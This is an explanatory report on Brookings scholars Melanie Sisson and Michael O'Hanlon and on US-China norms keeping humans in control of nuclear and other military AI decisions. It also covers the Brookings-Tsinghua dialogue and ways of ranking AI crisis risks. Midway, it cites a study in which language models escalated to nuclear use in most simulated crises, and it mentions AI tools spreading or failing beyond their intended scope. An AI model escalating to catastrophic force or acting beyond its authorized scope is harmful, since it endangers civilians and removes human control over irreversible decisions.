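# Brookings Talbott Center scholars on military AI norms with China

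## Who are these scholars, and what did Biden and Xi agree in 2024?

Melanie Sisson and Michael O'Hanlon are security scholars at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. Both have argued for limits on the military use of artificial intelligence that the United States and China could each accept. Most of these limits would be norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave, which governments may or may not write into a binding agreement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed one such norm, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. O'Hanlon traces that statement to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing, though this claim is harder to check than the statement itself.

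### The Talbott Center and the two authors

Sisson and O'Hanlon work in the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, named after a former Brookings president. Military AI is one of many subjects the center covers. Brookings' *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology* lists others, including grand strategy, defense budgets, arms control, nuclear doctrine and non-state armed groups. The center's scholars do not write on its behalf, and Brookings attaches a notice to its commentaries that each gives only its authors' views.

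O'Hanlon directs the center and is director of research for Brookings' Foreign Policy program. He specializes in defense strategy, military budgets and the use of force. According to his Brookings staff page, *Michael E. O'Hanlon*, as of August 2026, he served from 2021 to 2025 on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and consulted for a company called Forum AI in the spring of 2026. He bases his argument for human control of nuclear weapons on the history of three Cold War crises.

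Sisson has been a senior fellow at the center since 2021. In July 2026, her Brookings staff page, *Melanie W. Sisson*, listed her current subject as US nuclear strategy and the role of nuclear weapons in foreign policy. She came to Brookings from Govini, a young company selling AI for national security, and had earlier run a defense strategy program at the Stimson Center and spent nine years at RAND. Her CV, which Brookings posted under the same title, includes a 2021 paper on emerging technologies and nuclear deterrence, a 2022 brief on AI competition with China and a 2025 book on the rivalry between the two countries. She has proposed a way to choose which military uses of AI most need rules.

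### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

A Track II dialogue is a series of regular talks between experts from two countries who do not speak or negotiate for their governments. (Track I talks are official.) Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that its founders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it. The teams meet about twice a year, in third countries when they can travel, and had held eleven rounds by January 2025.

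The dialogue's participants are fairly close to government. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. The tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, had more than 30 participants. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among them a researcher from the US National Defense University, the head of geopolitics at the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese professor of military law and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations.

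Several participants described their methods at a public Brookings event in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, recalled that the teams published nothing for the first few years so that people could talk privately. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were the most useful documents, because if each side believes the other doesn't understand the failures, each has an excuse to weaken its own safeguards and rush systems into service. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution added crisis scenarios, written so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. In later games, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

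The dialogue's output is modest, consisting of some commentaries, a glossary of AI terms, and a handful of points on which the participants agree. Xiao and Zhu say these can reach officials because the two institutes invite official observers to the talks and send summary reports to government departments. On the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman of MIT, a member of the American team, said the dialogue appeals to governments because officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions and can take an idea from it or disown it entirely. He also conceded that no Track II dialogue can claim more access than official talks have. Deniability also makes the dialogue's influence hard to measure, since a government that borrows an idea has little reason to say where it found it.

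### The words from Lima

Each government published its own account of the Lima meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed the need to weigh the risks and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner."

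China's main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, has the same clause on nuclear weapons, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed." It omits the sentence on prudence in military AI, but that point appears in a second Chinese document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which the presidents call on both sides to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain." Beijing therefore endorsed both ideas but gave the broader one less prominence.

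Neither government's readout mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, but that sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, which implies the connection. China's state news agency, Xinhua, made the connection explicit in its English-language article *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which refers to human control "instead of AI."

Specialists usually describe the human role in an automated system in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. A human *on* the loop supervises and can stop the system. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody has any part in what the system does once it runs. The Lima sentence plainly excludes a nuclear launch with the human out of the loop. Neither readout defines "control," so it is unclear whether a supervisor with a veto would be enough.

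A larger gap is that the Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Under the Lima wording, software could sort the radar returns, judge that an attack was under way and give a president a ranked list of responses with four minutes to choose, as long as the president made the choice. Existing American policy is broader because it also covers the steps that inform the decision. Saalman (2026) reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires a person in the loop at every step that matters for "informing and executing" a choice to begin or end nuclear use.

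The statement is also not a treaty. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the American readout would present it as an agreement, but the readout used the word "affirmed." MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that it was neither a formal agreement nor even an exchange. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated over when and where to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for holding it. That seems right, and it explains why the text didn't need inspections or penalties. It also means that a government that changed its mind would break its leader's public word but no legal obligation.

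Verification would be hard in any case. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, points out that missiles and warheads can be counted, but nobody has a comparable way to count algorithms or establish everything a given one can do. The readouts also set no date for further work on the nuclear point. In Lima, Sullivan said he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry the understanding forward (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's language has since become vaguer. Saalman notes that its November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons are presumably included, so the white paper does not retract what Xi affirmed, but it does not repeat it.

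### What each side had said before

Washington had already committed to this principle in the posture review and in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In October 2024, a month before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum that, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures.

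China had moved more slowly. In a 2021 position paper at the United Nations, it asked for human control of "relevant weapon systems," a loose phrase it later used again. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a *Blueprint for Action* that included human control over nuclear use. Saalman reports that 63 countries endorsed it but China did not. Two months later, Xi affirmed that principle in Lima, and MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made the statement before. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed in Beijing, he declined to speak for the Chinese. He said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, a year earlier.

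### Did the dialogue lay the groundwork?

O'Hanlon has an answer to the reporter's question, or part of one. In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* he writes that five years of discussion in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. (He also words that decision more strongly than the readouts do: AI should "never" have the power to decide on nuclear war.)

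The best evidence for him is a Brookings commentary from spring 2024, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. It reports that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the Lima sentence and was published about seven months earlier. Officials could have received the idea through the observers and the summary reports.

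But the dialogue did not necessarily lead to the 2024 agreement just because it came first. American officials had held this policy since at least 2022 and did not need a think tank to suggest it. If the dialogue made a difference, it did so in Beijing, by getting people close to the government used to the proposition or by persuading them that it was not an American trap. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul summit, where the Chinese government would not endorse a document containing the principle, months after Chinese experts had agreed to it in the dialogue. Perhaps the government objected to the forum or to other parts of the text, but the experts' agreement was plainly not enough to secure its endorsement.

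Sullivan credits diplomats with the agreement. He says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate because China habitually suspected American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so accepting it meant that China had to distance itself visibly from Moscow. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable, but he doesn't credit them with the Lima statement and insists that they cannot replace direct contact between governments. As a former national security adviser, he has his own reasons to hold that view. The official talks had problems too. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a mismatch at the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, where American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and takes part in the Track II talks, called the meeting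 "shambolic."

The Brookings–Tsinghua group was also not the only unofficial channel. In the same week as the Geneva talks, another set of American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Several groups may therefore share any credit for preparing Chinese opinion. The organizers at Tsinghua did not foresee the Lima agreement. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu rated the chance of official talks on military AI as low.

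People inside the project differ on how much credit to claim for the agreement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, said at the January 2025 Brookings event that the progress on nuclear control "came from the publication of a common glossary." But the glossary appeared in August 2024, when, by Sullivan's account, the negotiation was already well under way. Kahl was more careful at the same event. He said that the dialogue had brought this area of agreement to light and that the presidents later "endorsed this principle," without saying that one caused the other. O'Hanlon goes further, but supporting his claim would take testimony from someone on the Chinese side that the reports from the dialogue changed a view in Beijing. None of the participants or officials quoted here offers any, so Kahl's version is safer for now.

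## Why does O'Hanlon oppose letting AI decide to start a nuclear war?

O'Hanlon defends the 2024 statement with a thought experiment. In his Brookings essay, *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he supposes that AI had existed during the Cold War and that a government had trusted it to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or whether to strike first at an enemy who seemed about to attack. He thinks such a system might have started a nuclear war on three occasions. He doesn't lay the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

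1. A system with that job would learn from the ideas, doctrines and procedures of its day, perhaps through many imaginary scenarios built on them.
2. It would therefore tend to act on them.
3. In three crises, the received thinking favored an attack or a dangerous escalation.
4. Each time, somebody went against it, and there was no war.
5. A machine in charge might therefore have started one, and no leader should give a machine that power.

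O'Hanlon worries that, even without a malfunction, an AI system could do what its makers trained it to do at a moment when their assumptions are wrong.

### Three crises

In October 1962, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had sent nuclear-capable missiles to Cuba, but they did not know how many warheads had arrived, and no sensor could show that there were none. Washington regarded the Western Hemisphere as off limits to hostile powers, and almost all of John F. Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. O'Hanlon thinks an AI system trained on that outlook would have agreed, rating the strikes as the cautious choice because they would destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them. But nearby Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops might have attacked the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Kennedy chose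 a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba. O'Hanlon traces Kennedy's caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the Bay of Pigs, the landing in Cuba that the bureaucracy had botched a year earlier.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to show five American intercontinental missiles, perhaps 20 minutes from detonation. The satellites had actually picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger, since five missiles would provoke retaliation while doing little damage to Soviet nuclear forces. O'Hanlon first says it is "anyone's guess" what AI would have done, but later in the essay he says that an AI-directed control center, or a different officer, would likely have drawn the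 wrong conclusion, for instance that the missiles were aimed at the Soviet leadership.

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 (O'Hanlon's introduction misdates it to October). Relations were already tense because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner that September and Washington was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, a very short flight from Moscow. During the exercise, NATO forces put dummy warheads on nuclear-capable aircraft. Soviet intelligence saw this but couldn't tell that the warheads were fake. Soviet forces then readied real ones, which American intelligence noticed. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, understood what had happened and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. O'Hanlon thinks most American officials might have suspected a trick, because they knew they were only exercising and believed the Soviets knew it too. He thinks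 an AI system trained on standard procedure would have recommended at least a nuclear alert. Both sides had plans for massive first strikes, so putting both arsenals on their highest alert could have been very dangerous.

### How far the ban would reach

O'Hanlon wants a wider ban than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, one that also covers conventional attacks on nuclear-capable weapons and weapons systems. He bases this on the Cuban missile crisis, where the option that most worries him was a conventional air strike, which the Lima wording would let a machine order.

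This rule is sensible, but its scope is hard to define. Many aircraft and missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so the rule would apply to much of a conventional war. It also leaves out targets that aren't weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI system with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner could see a strategic threat, even though neither side has put AI into its nuclear command.

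O'Hanlon's rule also would not cover the search for targets, so AI could find a submarine as long as a person ordered the attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that if AI could reliably track submarines and mobile launchers, the country that owns them might doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack, and both sides would have more reason to strike first. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

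O'Hanlon calls it imprudent to assume that people will always show restraint, and he concedes that a very good AI might have chosen restraint in these crises, perhaps more reliably than some humans. He is content for AI to advise and to act as a check on human thinking, but he objects to letting it make the decision.

### Do the cases support the argument?

All three crises ended without war, so they can't show that people are safer than machines. People have never blundered into nuclear war, which leaves no cases from which to estimate how often they would. Nor were the people involved all wise. Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers wanted the air strikes, and O'Hanlon doubts that another officer would have done as well as Petrov. In his account, the world was lucky in who held three particular jobs, which doesn't establish that human judgment is safe.

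In discussing the Petrov case, O'Hanlon says that prevailing doctrine likely required immediate retaliation for an incoming attack, but from what specialists know of Soviet procedure, that was closer to American practice. Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centers would have assessed it. An alarm could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, but the missiles would have stayed in place until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. A machine following this doctrine would not have launched before then.

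Petrov wasn't really defying his training, either. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and the warning showed only five. A programmer could give a machine the same inference in a line of code, so O'Hanlon can't treat it as something only a human could make. The rule would have its own weakness, since an enemy who discovered it could attack with a handful of missiles. The computer's error that night is better support for O'Hanlon's position. Its designers were proud that software, not people, assessed the satellite data, but the software reported an attack that wasn't happening.

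A false alarm from November 1979, which O'Hanlon doesn't discuss, would support his argument better. Somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. A realistic tape reproduces all the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin concludes that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. More sensors or a better algorithm wouldn't have helped, because the error lay outside the data and someone had to ask whether the data were real.

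Able Archer is the least certain of the three cases because historians dispute how close it came to war. Some believe that Soviet leaders feared an attack, while others think the Soviet military took a limited precaution and never expected one. If the second group is right, Perroots still gave good advice, but much less depended on it.

O'Hanlon's first premise also fits a purpose-built system better than a present-day language model. Language models learn from a large share of the text on the internet, including many admiring accounts of Petrov, but it isn't clear that this makes them more restrained. A King's College London study that drew headlines in February 2026 found that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Nobody dies in a simulation, so the figure is poor evidence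 of what a model would do in a real crisis, but it gives no reason to think that broader training data has solved the problem O'Hanlon describes. Shanahan adds that there is very little real experience to learn from. States have used nuclear weapons in only two instances, and few crises have come close to nuclear use, so a model has to rely heavily on war games and theories of escalation, which is close to the training O'Hanlon imagined.

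The remaining argument is modest but probably sufficient. Established doctrine can be badly wrong in a crisis, and if a human makes the decision, somebody might notice the error. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, and leaving the decision to a human has little downside, except perhaps for a state that plans to launch within minutes of a warning.

### Warning and advice

O'Hanlon's cases support a broader rule than the one he defends. Of the three men he discusses, only Kennedy could have ordered an attack. Petrov reported warnings, and Perroots advised his superiors. A rule that reserves only the final decision for a human, as the 2024 statement does, would not have protected Petrov's or Perroots's role. When O'Hanlon imagines AI in the Able Archer crisis, it recommends an alert rather than ordering one.

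Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, made the general objection three weeks after Lima. Today's AI can invent facts, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and attackers can tamper with it. Errors can spread through a complex system unnoticed, or faster than anyone can supervise, even if a person makes the final decision. Some people trust AI too much, and others ignore it when they shouldn't. In the extreme case Lin describes, the leader's only information comes from the software. Petrov doubted the satellites' report partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If software had merged every source into a single assessment, he would have had less reason to question it.

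Shanahan is most concerned about systems outside nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. For example, an analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment, and the result might enter nuclear planning without being labeled as AI-generated. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI's spread into neighboring systems was "all but certain."

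More recent evidence fits that forecast. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continues on some, such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement on human control a valuable first step but say much work remains.

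Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China agree on a limit for the chance of an accidental nuclear launch, such as one in ten million per year, and let each country decide how to meet it. American regulators had set a similar limit for nuclear reactors by 1986, deciding that each reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material. Engineers would list the events that could begin an accidental launch and estimate how often each safeguard would fail.

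As an invented example, suppose an AI system reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, human operators miss it one time in 100, and the leader acts on it one time in 100. The chance of an accidental launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million per year, which is right at the ceiling. If the operators come to trust the machine and miss half of its errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000 per year, even with a human still in the loop.

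The calculation is weak because nobody knows the real figures. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organizational failings badly, and in this example the human failing determines the result. They also accept that the calculation may prove impossible, but think that discovering this would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They may be right, but two rival governments are unlikely to share the details of their warning systems to find out, and could much more easily agree on a simple rule about who decides.

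O'Hanlon can answer much of this objection without giving up his position. He never claimed that a human decision was enough, and he could extend his rule to require an independent human check on warnings and advice, which would follow from his own cases. But the extended rule would be less simple than the Lima sentence. AI can also help with warning, for instance by resolving conflicting signals faster, so governments would have to argue about each use.

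### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' guest commentary rejects the premise that any government is tempted to let AI decide. Politicians don't lack confidence in their own judgment, the author argues, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. On this view the ban was easy for Biden and Xi because neither would have considered the alternative. (Sullivan's account of more than a year of negotiation suggests that it wasn't so easy.)

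The author thinks AI makes *humans* more likely to start a nuclear war in three ways. It contributes to an arms race in which each side fears falling behind for good. It makes deception and miscalculation easier. It also helps guide maneuvering hypersonic weapons that defenders detect late, which could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The author would rather regulate those weapons than ban letting AI decide to start a nuclear war, which no one plans to do.

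This view also suggests that time to think may have mattered as much as Kennedy's temperament in the Cuban crisis. Many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first frantic days, and officials dropped them after more thought. If time mattered that much, a ban on AI launch decisions does little for a president who has six minutes to decide. O'Hanlon can reply that the two measures don't compete, and that a shorter warning time is what would make automation attractive.

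A government might also automate nuclear launches to make its threats more believable, whether or not it trusts a machine's judgment. If carrying out a threat would bring nuclear retaliation, the other side may not believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a leader who hands the launch to a computer appears to have given up the option of backing down. They tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

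Reading a scenario is much easier than facing a real ultimatum, and a real government would also have to convince its enemy that the automation existed and that no one could switch it off. Still, the result complicates O'Hanlon's argument. He warns that a machine might launch when a human would hold back, but that is why a leader bent on coercion would want one. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for defensive reasons. Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, watched for signs of a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it lost contact with the leadership. A person would still make the final decision, but Soviet leaders had arranged in advance to give up control of it. Some American writers want the United States to have a Dead Hand of its own.

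The history O'Hanlon cites won't dissuade a leader who wants an AI that won't back down. O'Hanlon could point out that such an AI might destroy its owner over a false alarm. A norm might also make building one more politically damaging, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry mainly about Russia, which was not a party to the Lima statement.

### What American law requires

On 23 December 2024, Biden signed the first statutory provision to follow the Lima meeting, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defense policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." One of these safeguards is the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The commentary in AI Frontiers describes this as a call for a human in the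 loop. That is a generous reading, because the section contains no outright prohibition or penalty, and the phrase concerns carrying out a president's decision and doesn't mention the warnings and advice behind it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks.

Executive policy goes further. In May 2026, the Trump administration reaffirmed the 2022 posture review's commitment to a human in the loop for both informing and executing nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" covers at least part of the work that Petrov and Perroots did. But a later administration could drop this policy without asking Congress.

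Congress is considering a stricter law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defense act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, so the draft, like the 2024 statement, does not cover targeting.

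The draft then stalled when a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include limits on military AI in the act. Until a new law passes, Section 1638 remains in force.

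## How does Sisson propose to choose which military uses of AI to govern?

Sisson asks which military uses of AI the United States and China should limit if they can agree on only a few limits, whereas O'Hanlon starts with one danger and argues for a rule against it. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had struggled with Sisson's question. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, said that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks, but the group kept facing the question of which ones. Some of the risks people raised were older cybersecurity worries that AI had made worse.

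In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes a method for choosing which military uses of AI to govern, with the aim of protecting civilians from harms that could be as large as human extinction. She separates governance, which tries to make crises less likely, from preparedness, which tries to limit the damage when one happens. A rule that no drone may fire without a person's approval would be governance, while a plan to restore a city's electricity after a cyberattack would be preparedness. Sisson writes almost entirely about governance, which can take the form of joint statements, binding agreements or confidence-building measures (steps that make each side less suspicious of the other, such as exchanging information). She thinks governance will last only if the US and Chinese governments both accept the method for choosing what to govern.

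### How a crisis unfolds

Sisson wants to prevent what she calls an AI-powered military crisis, a confrontation between states that begins with the failure or use of a military system containing AI. Such a crisis has four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In an invented example, software on an armed patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for a naval vessel (initiation), and the drone fires (action). The crew dies (effect), and their government jams the network that controls the drones (response).

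In Sisson's model, an accident and a deliberate attack look alike to the other state, because it can observe only what the military system did. This is the most useful idea in the model, since it explains how two governments that both want to avoid a war could end up in one. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. She gives this warning in her essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues.

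A crisis can start with a technical failure or with a government's use of a system. Sisson lists three kinds of failure:

- an error in the AI model that engineers can identify
- an error they can't identify, because nobody can trace how the model reached its output (she puts malicious AI here too)
- a signal that something in nature has distorted, as when sunlight on clouds fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983

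The false alarm of 1979 is harder to place. The computer worked and nature played no part, but somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

Sisson divides governments' uses of AI into four kinds, based on their effect and whether the government intended them. A government can disrupt another system, for example by corrupting its data or flooding it with traffic, or destroy it with a cyberattack or a physical weapon. Either act can be deliberate, or it can be accidental or unauthorized. The list leaves out attackers who work for no government, such as a criminal group that takes over a military drone. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, suggests that governments also classify risks by who starts the crisis, including nonstate groups.

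The harmed state may limit the damage at home, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it uses AI in its response, that AI can fail too. Suppose the government in the drone example uses an AI cyber tool for jamming, and the tool spreads to a satellite link that carries nuclear warnings. This would start a second, more dangerous crisis that neither government intended. Sisson therefore wants governance to cover responses as well as the original causes.

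The American members of the dialogue define an out-of-control crisis more narrowly. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which they have since expanded, lists two forms. In one, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, or at all. In the other, a government has used AI, and governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side's escalation is intentional. Sisson's model also covers the smaller incidents that might lead to such a crisis.

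### Three ways to rank the dangers

Since two rivals can't negotiate about everything at once, Sisson thinks they need a ranking, and she describes three ways to make one. They could rank dangers by risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of AI system might cause a crisis. Or they could start with the types expected to be ready for military use soonest.

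Governments would also have to decide how much weight to give the severity of harm to civilians. They could make it the top priority whichever method they use, combine it with other criteria, or disregard it and govern, for example, the uses closest to deployment.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Probability covers some fixed period, and seriousness runs from 1 to 10.

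| Danger | Probability | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance error | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 9 | Already |
| Drone clash | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 14 | 2029 |
| Cyberattack on NC3 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 2027 |

Three dangers can stand in only six orders, and these numbers can produce all six:

| Ranking rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
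| Risk | Surveillance error | Drone clash | Cyberattack on NC3 |
| Risk, if the cyberattack's probability is 0.08 | Cyberattack on NC3 | Surveillance error | Drone clash |
| Number of scenarios | Drone clash | Surveillance error | Cyberattack on NC3 |
| Nearness to deployment | Surveillance error | Cyberattack on NC3 | Drone clash |
| Severity alone | Cyberattack on NC3 | Drone clash | Surveillance error |
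| Severity × number of scenarios | Drone clash | Cyberattack on NC3 | Surveillance error |

Raising the cyberattack's probability from 0.02 to 0.08 increases its risk from 0.2 to 0.8 and moves it from last place to first. Any probability above 0.06 would put it first. No one has enough experience of such attacks to tell a 2% chance from an 8% chance.

The seriousness scores are just as unreliable. Scores of 10 and 3 imply that a cyberattack on NC3 is a little over three times as bad as a surveillance error. If the attack could lead to nuclear war, 1,000 might be a fairer score, and its risk would then be 20 even at the lower probability. The glossary's definition of catastrophic risk could give such a scale a fixed point. It covers events that would do lasting harm to a fifth or more of a country's people, or would immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment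 unusable. Scenario counts are similarly unreliable because they depend on how finely people divide the scenarios. A drone clash near Taiwan and another in the South China Sea could count as one or two.

Ranking dangers separately also ignores how one crisis can start another, which is central to Sisson's own model. A fairly harmless failure may deserve a high rank because of what it can set off. For example, if one surveillance error in ten provoked a cyberattack on NC3, the average seriousness of a surveillance error would rise from 3 to 4, and its risk from 0.6 to 0.8.

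Sisson doesn't recommend any of the methods. There is no accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of crisis, nobody can foresee every scenario, and predictions about readiness need constant updating. She sees no basis for thinking that one method would prevent more crises, or more serious ones, than another. But she doesn't think this uncertainty excuses governments from acting.

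### Would better records help?

Sun agrees that nobody can calculate the probabilities, because there is too little data on how AI fails in military use. He suggests that militaries collect this data by keeping detailed logs of errors they understand, such as faulty algorithms, bad data or disconnected sensors, sorted by type and impact. For errors they can't explain, they would write regular reports on cases where a system's decision was far from what they expected, such as when a drone misidentified a target.

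Such logs would probably improve the estimate for surveillance errors, which happen often enough to be counted. They would help much less with a cyberattack on NC3, because the first one recorded might be catastrophic. They would also do little for a joint ranking unless the two militaries shared them, which each might resist because a log of a weapon's failures could show the other how to defeat it.

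In the meantime, Sun favors a hybrid ranking in which governments deal first with systems close to deployment but keep watching immature technologies that might suddenly come into use. He thinks closeness to deployment is the most practical of Sisson's criteria. The ranking is sensible, but the definition of "close" has to allow for the pace of diplomacy. By Sullivan's account, the one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If that is typical, a system that will be ready next year is already urgent. The ranking also doesn't account for severity, so a minor danger in service today could take priority over a much worse one that is three years off.

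By June 2026, Sun was applying a similar approach to nuclear weapons. In his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identifying the risks in each. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should also weigh the possible benefits of using it there. His breakdown is more detailed than Sisson's categories and probably more useful to negotiators, since "AI in NC3" covers everything from translating intercepted messages to recommending a launch.

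### Limits on what nobody can see

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl mainly objects that agreeing on a ranking would leave the harder problem of finding limits that are technically and politically feasible. Research on earlier arms control suggests that states struggle to cooperate when they can't easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. AI poses this problem because the same software, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may run on both military and civilian networks. An outside observer can also hardly tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. Enough openness to reassure a rival might also expose a state's weaknesses or help the rival's spies.

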